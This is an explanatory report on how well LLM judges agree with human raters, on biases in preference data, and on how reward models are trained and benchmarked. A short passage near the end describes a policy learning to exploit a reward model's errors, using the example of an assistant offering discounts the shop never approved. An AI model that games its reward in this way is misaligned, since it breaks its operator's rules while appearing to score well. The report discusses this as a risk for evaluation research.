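GDPval compares its automated grader with individual experts. Some studies use the experts' average instead, which is easier to match because averaging removes some of each person's inconsistency. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on one quality, while two LLM judges had kappas of at least 0.63 with the experts' average. The paper cautions that this does not mean the judges outperformed the experts.

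### Biases and Lambert's rule of thumb

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and preference data from AI models is the reverse. Noise varies from one label to the next, whereas bias pushes many labels in the same direction. Lambert calls the rule colloquial and says he heard it in early debates about replacing human feedback with AI feedback. The low kappas among people support the claim that human data is noisy. The claim that it has low bias is harder to assess, since Lambert himself warns that people tend to prefer long answers, certain formats, agreeable answers and particular opening words.

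The evidence is clearest for formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. Structured answers may also have been better in other ways, so the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to change one feature at a time, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models strongly favoured the structured versions and differed from the human majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs, so people usually favoured them too.

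The same experiment found no general human preference for agreeable answers. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases. Across all five features, which included length, jargon and vagueness, human choices had a weak negative correlation with the exaggerated feature (−0.12 on average), compared with +0.36 for a reward model. However, the flattery was addressed to an imaginary user, and someone who has just expressed an opinion may react differently to praise for it. Lambert mentions the related open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

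In these studies, people disagree about length more than they are biased by it, as the next part of this section shows. There is even less evidence that opening words bias raters. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* as the source for this bias, but judging by its title, it concerns models trained on preferences, not the raters themselves.

Raters' explanations are a poor test for bias. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia used a language model to classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Only 5.9 per cent mentioned style (length was a separate category) and 1.4 per cent mentioned factors related to sycophancy. Nvidia took this as a sign that its guidelines had directed raters' attention to substance. The raters may also have left out reasons that the guidelines discouraged, or not noticed that formatting had influenced them.

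Lambert's rule therefore works best as a comparison between people and models, and it holds better for flattery than for lists. It does not hold for every group of raters, since the crowd workers in the study by Kumar and colleagues were both inconsistent and systematically generous. Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on what the label is for. A fondness for lists is a real preference if the developer wants to know what people like, but a source of error if the label should show which answer is correct.

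### Error, values and averaging

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a label may be unsatisfactory. The refund example shows why averaging is not a remedy for all of them:

| Source | Refund example | Effect of averaging several ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater overlooks a false promise of a credit-card refund | Removes most isolated mistakes |
| Ambiguity | The guidelines don't say how to score an accurate but curt reply | Conceals a gap in the guidelines |
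| Impossibility | The rater cannot see whether the shop recorded the refund | Combines several guesses |
| Subjectivity | One rater wants a full explanation and another wants one sentence | Keeps the majority's taste or a midpoint |
| Identity | A rater submits a chatbot's choice as their own | Mixes AI preferences into human data |

If each rater independently gives the right label 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time and a majority of five 94.2 per cent. But if each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing a badly reasoned answer because it is neatly formatted, a majority of three chooses it 64.8 per cent of the time, so voting strengthens the shared bias.

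Disagreements over values need different treatment, because there is no single right label. If 60 per cent of customers want a short explanation and 40 per cent want a full one, a large panel's majority vote will nearly always favour the short one, and the label will look as certain as if everyone had agreed. An average can also hide the disagreement. If half the raters give a blunt reply 5 and the other half give it 1, the mean is 3, which nobody chose. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from mistakes or unclear methods and "signal" when it comes from people's beliefs and experience, and recommends keeping and analysing the signal. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to experts.

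This second kind seems to be common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets. After they set aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The weighted kappas were 0.268 and 0.389. The HelpSteer2 figure is far below Nvidia's 0.706, partly because *Diverging Preferences* includes the ratings that Nvidia had filtered out.

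They then read samples of the disagreements and classified the causes, allowing more than one for each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer, which raters may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreements therefore came from taste or unclear requests. The classification was partly subjective, since the three researchers who did it agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

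Developers who treat all disagreement as error may discard good labels or blame the wrong people. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers saw low agreement, rejected the work of many raters and refused to pay for it, even though unclear instructions or items that nobody could judge were the more likely cause of so much disagreement.

Asking the same people again later can help separate slips from firm preferences. A rater who made a slip will often change the answer, while one who firmly prefers short replies should repeat it. The test is imperfect because people may remember their first answer or change their minds, and researchers have not agreed how long to wait. A survey that Harvey and colleagues cite found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a test.

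## How closely do LLM judges match human raters?

On narrow tasks with explicit criteria, some LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. On broader questions of quality, their agreement is often lower, and the result depends on which raters a study uses and how it combines their labels. Averaging reduces errors that vary from run to run, but it doesn't remove errors that recur in every run or that judges from different companies share.

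### From rubric to verdict

Suppose the shop wants a judge to score the assistant's explanation of the tablet refund. The developer's software builds a prompt from a rubric, the conversation and an optional reference. The rubric might ask whether the reply states that the money will go to a gift card, gives the reason, and sounds considerate. The reference could be the shop's refund policy or a reply written by experienced staff. The prompt also sets the form of the verdict. A standard prompt in RewardBench 2, a test of judges and reward models, asks for a short explanation and then a whole number from 1 to 10. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) took the last whole number in the response as the score and repeated the call if there was none.

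Software can also work out a score from the probability that the judge assigns to each possible number. If the judge gives a 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is

0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used this method, which avoids the randomness of generated text but gives developers no explanation to inspect.

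A reference matters most when the reply could mislead the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it still did so in 6 cases, often because it copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and then used its own solution as a reference. Current models are much better at maths, but a judge that has never seen the shop's policy could still accept a confident misstatement of it.

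When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues made each comparison twice, swapping the replies' positions, and recorded a tie unless the same reply won both times. Randomising the order across a large set of comparisons takes half as many calls and roughly cancels out the effect in the average, though individual verdicts may still be wrong. Scoring each reply alone avoids the problem with even fewer calls. Ten versions of the assistant form 45 pairs, which take 90 calls per customer message to compare with swapping, while single scores take 10. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between replies.

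LLM judges usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt might produce a score of 6 on one run and 8 on the next. Developers can run the judge several times and average the scores.

### Do judges agree with people as well as people do?

The claim that LLM judges closely match human raters goes back to Zheng and colleagues. In their study, six chat models answered 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 compared the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent.

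The higher pair of figures became better known, but it leaves out many of the difficult cases. Removing ties left only 859 of the 1,343 votes in the comparison between GPT-4 and people, and the ties included every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time without ties and a third of the time with them. Corrected for this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with people is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, and the human figures are 0.62 and 0.45. GPT-4 therefore agreed with these raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but in both cases the agreement was much weaker than "85 per cent" suggests. Agreement also rose from about 70 per cent when the models being compared were similar in quality to nearly 100 per cent when they were very unequal.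 A developer choosing between two similar versions of an assistant should expect agreement closer to 70 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual people. Many later studies measured how well a judge agrees with the median or average of several people, which is an easier target, and compared that with how well individuals agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) criticises this comparison. If three raters score a reply 3, 4 and 5, a judge that gives it a 4 agrees perfectly with the median, even though no two raters agree with each other. A fairer test removes one rater from the panel, compares that rater with the median of the others, and uses the result as the human baseline.

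He and colleagues applied this test to published judge scores for three software tasks. On code readability, the judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the median human rating, while a person left out of the panel had an alpha of 0.40 with the median of the rest. The judge's alpha looks better when compared with the alpha among the humans, which was 0.23. The sample of 124 pieces of code was too small for the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 to be statistically significant, but the judge scored below the human baseline in all nine such comparisons across the three tasks.

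Judges can also seem to outperform people on the items that people dispute most. On code summaries whose three raters all gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. To check this, He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater also appeared to beat the other two, and by more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries. The advantage can therefore arise from the selection alone, because choosing items on which raters disagree guarantees that their agreement will look poor beside anyone else's.

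Newer models were not reliably closer than GPT-4 to the human baseline. In a study by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 judged commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. On how well a message described the change, the three had alphas of 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41 but below the human baseline of 0.65. On how well it explained the reason for the change, they had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64, below both GPT-4 (0.75) and the human baseline (0.78). The study used the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, so the newer models might do better with prompts written for them.

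LLM judges match human raters better on more closely defined tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of question answering, three people labelled each of 1,994 items and had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. Of 54 judges, 27 met the study's criteria for human-level agreement or better. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges to check specific properties of proposed laws, such as whether a model had merely recalled a known one. The judges' kappas with the combined labels of five experts were between 0.77 and 0.84. Comparing judges with combined labels has the weakness that He and colleagues describe, but the study also compared the judges with each expert separately, and those kappas were 0.66 to 0.88. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.62 to 0.91, so the judges seem to have matched individual experts on this task.

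### Which people, and which quality?

How closely an LLM judge agrees with humans can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan showed this with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had each rated every summary on four qualities, and the dataset keeps the two groups' ratings separate. Narayanan had one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, score all the summaries, then calculated how its scores correlated with each group's average. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

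| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowd worker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would probably consider this judge usable after testing it against the experts, but would discard it after testing it against the crowd. Each crowd worker's ratings predicted the others' fairly well, so the ratings weren't random, but the workers seem to have measured something different from what the experts measured. The crowd's ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, whereas the experts' ratings differed clearly between systems. As Narayanan moved from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times larger, the judge's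 average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed at or below about 0.05.

SummEval had already reported that the experts' and crowd workers' ratings were almost unrelated. The cause is unclear, partly because the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once. Few datasets separate two groups' ratings of the same items, so nobody knows how common such a split is. Even so, an agreement figure means little unless its author says who the raters were. If the shop tests its judge against trained staff, good agreement is no evidence that the judge can predict what customers think.

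Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites kappas of 0.17 to 0.86 between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered the same 21 questions in Kumar and colleagues' study of empathic communication. The highest kappa was for whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which usually appears in the text as a question. The lowest was for whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Experts also found that question hard, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of them, but the judge agreed with them much less.

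The median kappa between the judge and the experts across the 21 questions was 0.60, slightly above the median of 0.58 between experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judge approached expert reliability. However, they compared the judge with the experts' median rating but compared the experts with one another, which probably favors the judge. The median also obscures the kappa of 0.17 for dismissive replies, the result that would matter most to a shop whose customers are often annoyed. A judge with a kappa that low would miss many dismissive replies or flag many harmless ones.

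A judge may still rank whole systems correctly when its individual scores are unreliable. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to interpret remarks from interviews with maths teachers. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broadly agreed with human raters about which models did better, but its scores were very different from theirs, especially for remarks with a nuanced or non-literal meaning. Han and colleagues recommend using such a judge to rule out weak models, not to replace human judgement. Their human ratings covered only 60 interpretations, 12 from each model, so even the ranking is uncertain.

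### Consistency and correctness

An LLM judge can give the same wrong score every time, so checking its consistency, which requires no human labels, doesn't show whether it matches human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the replies, and Qwen did so for 92.3 per cent. Nine people also scored the replies, and their average scores had correlations of only 0.275 with LLaMA's scores and 0.340 with Qwen's. On average, LLaMA scored the replies 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen nearly 10 points higher.

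Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain these results, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967, much higher than in most rating studies. The replies came from a very small, old model, and the judges were weak by current standards, so the size of the gap won't apply to stronger judges. But the more consistent of the two judges was also the less accurate, so checking a judge's consistency is a poor substitute for comparing it with human raters.

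Other judges are much less consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three larger open models three times each on the questions from Zheng and colleagues' study. Even the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of the comparisons.

An obvious remedy is to turn off random sampling, so that the judge always chooses its most probable output. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on a different task, in which the judge had to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with an article:

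| Judge | Average of single runs | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Turning off sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three runs with sampling on made them more accurate, because it removed some of the random variation instead of fixing one possible result. With commercial models, turning off sampling may not even guarantee repeatable scores. Lail and Markham set GPT-5.4's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and still gained 4.6 percentage points by averaging eight runs.

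### What repeated scoring can fix

Lail and Markham tested repeated scoring on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four answers, one of them correct. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and passed on a question only if the correct answer had the highest average score. A tie for first counted as a failure. They also tried adding one sentence of criteria for each type of question. For maths, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate.

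| GPT-5.4 as judge | One run | Average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With task-specific criteria | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 with both techniques had the best result, 85.8 per cent. Lail and Markham describe this as a gain of 13.5 percentage points, but the baseline of 72.3 per cent comes from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with neither technique. Within a single model, GPT-5.4, the gain was 11.9 points. About 70 per cent of the benefit of repetition came from the first three runs.

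Breaking ties accounts for some of the improvement. With only ten possible scores, a single run of GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4 per cent of the questions, and averaging eight runs reduced this to 4.5 per cent. When the right answer is one of two that tie, even choosing between them at random would be correct half the time. A developer whose scoring rules already handle ties differently can therefore expect a smaller gain.

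Averaging more runs helps only up to a point, because it doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors. Suppose a reply deserves a 4, but the judge's prompt leaves out the shop's refund policy, and its scores range from 5 to 9 with an average of 7. A single score could be 1 to 5 points too high, while the average of a hundred would be very close to 7, still about 3 points too high. Adding the refund policy to the prompt could correct the remaining error, which is one reason to improve the criteria before paying for more runs.

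### Why nine judges can amount to two

Using judges from different companies could solve this problem if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had already been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

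The value of the extra judges depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. When φ is 0, nine judges count as nine, and when φ is 1 they count as one. Kohli measured an average of 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

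All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8 per cent) and far below the roughly 94 per cent that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

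Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the apparent errors are defensible minority readings. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from the original RewardBench, which is closer to the usual work of a judge. There the panel was worth 1.99 votes and was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for its best member. But a developer can't tell which member is best without correct labels, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad judge.

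These results are compatible with the gains that Lail and Markham found by averaging repeated scores from one judge with a lot of random variation. Kohli instead combined single verdicts from judges at temperature zero, where most of the remaining error was systematic. Combining several judges can still help if the developer uses their disagreements. In a training experiment in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), a plain average of several judges' scores was no better than the best single judge. The combination did better than every single judge when the researchers gave confident judges more weight and excluded answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. This method cannot catch mistakes that all the judges make, since those produce no disagreement.

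### Position, length and self-preference

One error that LLM judges share is position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. In Zheng and colleagues' test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the order was swapped in 65 per cent of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8 per cent. Newer models still have the bias. In Kohli's test on RewardBench, all nine judges favoured the answer labelled A, despite a warning in the prompt. Adding more judges therefore won't cancel the effect, but judging each pair in both orders will turn many of the affected verdicts into ties.

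The evidence on length is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that each contained a list and lengthened them by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7 per cent of the time. More recent studies of ordinary differences in length found weaker effects. In Tiwari's study, longer replies received slightly higher scores from LLaMA and slightly lower ones from Qwen, and controlling for length hardly changed either judge's agreement with people. Narayanan's judge did respond to length, but this explained little of the difference in its scores between summarisation systems. Neither study tested deliberate padding, which these judges might still favour.

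Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. Zheng and colleagues therefore used human votes as a baseline. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 per cent higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges also favoured other companies' models. The researchers concluded they had too little data to establish a bias. In GDPval, the GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it graded work by OpenAI's stronger models. This gives some reason for concern about later judges, but it doesn't show that the grader favoured that work.

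Developers can avoid direct self-preference by using a judge from another company, but this does little to make its errors independent. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

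## What does a reward model learn from preferences?

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers to the same prompt a rater would choose. Its scores are the numbers that make the choices in its training data most probable.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually start with an existing language model and replace its last layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next word. The new layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and reply into one number. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early open model, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*). The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

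The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these scores to the raters' choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here r is a reply's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the rater actually made:

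loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a rater prefers the reply that explains the gift-card rule to one that only apologises, and a partly trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The 0.8 difference gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the rater had chosen the apology, that choice would have had a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17.

An update then raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other. The update is scaled by the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose the explanation and 0.69 if the rater chose the apology. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore hardly change the model.

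Raters sometimes rank several replies to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt in a single batch and averaged their losses. Otherwise, Lambert explains, the reward model overfits to prompts that have many replies.

The standard loss also doesn't account for how strongly a rater preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta included this information by subtracting a margin from the difference between the reward model's scores. If a rater gave the two replies 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and a score difference of 0.8 in favor of the winner would then produce a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

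### Scores from different prompts

Adding 5 to both scores in the example does not change their difference, so the loss stays the same. The amount added can also differ between prompts. Training on pairs therefore determines the gap between the scores of two replies to the tablet customer, but not whether a reply to that customer that scores 1.2 is worse than a reply about a broken kettle that scores 2.0.

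This makes it risky to use the score as an absolute measure of quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) set score thresholds for six reward models on half of a set of prompts from HelpSteer, Nvidia's collection of rated replies. For five of the six, a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the replies in that half kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent in a second collection, HelpSteer2. Some of the increase may reflect better replies, because the two collections drew on different sources. Even so, a shop that automatically sends every reply above a threshold can't assume that the threshold will be as strict when customers start to ask different questions.

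Scores from different prompts are still partly comparable in practice. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the replies to 378 prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores, those replies had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate replies, and selected again. This left every comparison within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected replies fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt averages must therefore have carried some information about quality, even in the three models trained only on pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to check it for each model.

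Absolute labels are a more dependable basis for absolute scores. In another experiment, the researchers trained small reward models on individual ratings. A model that had to match each prompt's average rating selected replies rated about 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained only on differences within prompts. Its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3 against 76.1 per cent, so a developer can't choose the best model for thresholds from paired comparisons alone.

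For questions with right and wrong answers, developers can train an outcome reward model on answers labeled correct or incorrect. The model then estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. This probability is meaningful on its own, but it is learned from correctness labels, not from anyone's preferences.

### What one number leaves out

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of customers want a short explanation of the refund rather than a full one. A reward model that fits their choices scores the short explanation ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. It would learn the same difference if every customer found the two replies almost equal and chose the short one 60 per cent of the time. The score doesn't distinguish customers who are split between firm, opposite preferences from customers who hardly care.

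Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63 per cent on a well-known set of preference pairs from Anthropic. It also cites a proof that, when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, Bradley-Terry training amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that ranks an option by how often it beats the alternatives. A Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. If the short explanation saves most customers a few seconds but leaves a minority unable to get their refund, it still scores higher.

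Some sets of preferences don't fit any single scale. Customers as a group might prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each customer's own ranking is consistent. No set of scores for the three replies can match all three preferences. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert connects this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options while meeting a few basic fairness conditions.

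The score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's personal taste. An accurate but curt reply may get the same score as a friendly reply with a small mistake, and a developer who sees only the score can't tell them apart. Reward models with several outputs can score these qualities separately, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Wang and colleagues tried to preserve the disagreement instead. Their model generates many possible scores for the same reply, and the scores tend to form more separate clusters when human raters disagree more. A developer can use the spread of scores to send doubtful cases to a person. To train a policy, however, the researchers average the scores into a single number again.

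### How well does RewardBench 2 predict results?

Developers often test reward models on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the source of the questions that Lail and Markham used for LLM judges. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of the six domains, the reward model must pick the one acceptable reply out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

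The last column of the table shows the results of an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the highest average in the original study.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers identified good replies | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLM judges had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 66.3 |
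| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus on the question | 495 | Altered prompts produced the off-topic replies | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without a large gap between the scores of correct answers such as "red" and "green". The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the precise instructions domain, with 160 prompts, counts as much as the focus domain, with 495.

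Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 84.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, when it followed a written procedure to choose criteria, run checks and record evidence. With extra material for each question, it reached 86.0. The only commercial models in the comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the strongest current models might score higher.

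These labels mostly record whether a reply is correct or appropriate, not whether people like it. Malik and colleagues chose them because preferences are subjective. A high score is therefore good evidence that a reward model can recognise errors, but weak evidence that it can predict which tone the shop's customers prefer.

A reward model's ability to recognise errors depends heavily on the language model it is built on. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at maths than those built on Llama models ten times as large. Preference pairs can teach a reward model to favour correct solutions, but the model still needs enough mathematical ability to identify them.

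A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a good predictor of the quality of the answers it selects. Malik and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, then used 113 reward models to choose the best answer. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

The benchmark is much worse at predicting how well a reward model works in training. The researchers trained the same small policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Some low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy, because they were built on a different language model from the policy or had learned from different prompts.

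The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a worse mismatch with the first RewardBench: among the top reward models, higher scores went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own policy, rather than simply download the highest-scoring one.

### Why reward models go out of date

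In the usual form of RLHF, developers train the reward model first and then freeze its weights. Reinforcement learning then updates only the policy, after every batch of replies. The reward model scores these replies without any human judgments of them, so it gets no new preferences to learn from.

The people who gave the original labels may change their minds, or the shop may get customers with different tastes. Lambert notes that preferences depend on time and context, which is a problem when developers collect a label once and keep reusing it.

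The replies also change during training. Early versions of the shop's assistant might write many rude or confused messages, and the raters' choices would teach the reward model to give higher scores to polite, clear ones. Later, nearly all the replies are polite and clear, but a few offer discounts that the shop never approved. If no pair in the reward model's training data included such an offer, its score for one is an extrapolation. That score looks as precise as any other but may be wrong, and a policy that trains on it may learn to exploit the error.

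The remedy is to collect on-policy data, meaning labels on replies from the current version of the policy. The developer gathers recent customer messages, has the assistant write two replies to each, asks raters to choose between them, and retrains the reward model with the new pairs. These pairs cover the mistakes the assistant makes now, including the unapproved discounts.

The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues support this argument indirectly. They show that a good reward model can fail when it doesn't match the policy, but the mismatch came from the choice of base model and prompts, not from gradual change during training. Measuring the value of fresh labels would require comparing old and new pairs with the same reward model design. Lambert still lists on-policy preference data among the field's open questions.

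### Human pairs, AI pairs and written reasoning

A developer can also have an LLM judge choose between the replies and train a reward model on its verdicts. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same, and the finished model contains no record of who chose. If the judge favours flattering replies more than people do, as the judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did, the reward model learns that preference, and training it on more of the judge's pairs does not correct this.

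Preference pairs labelled by people have their own noise and biases, so it is hard to say whether they produce better reward models than pairs labelled by an LLM judge. A fair test would have people and a judge label the same replies, then train one reward model on each set of labels and keep everything else the same. Comparing existing reward models doesn't settle the question, because they usually also differ in their prompts, replies and underlying language models.

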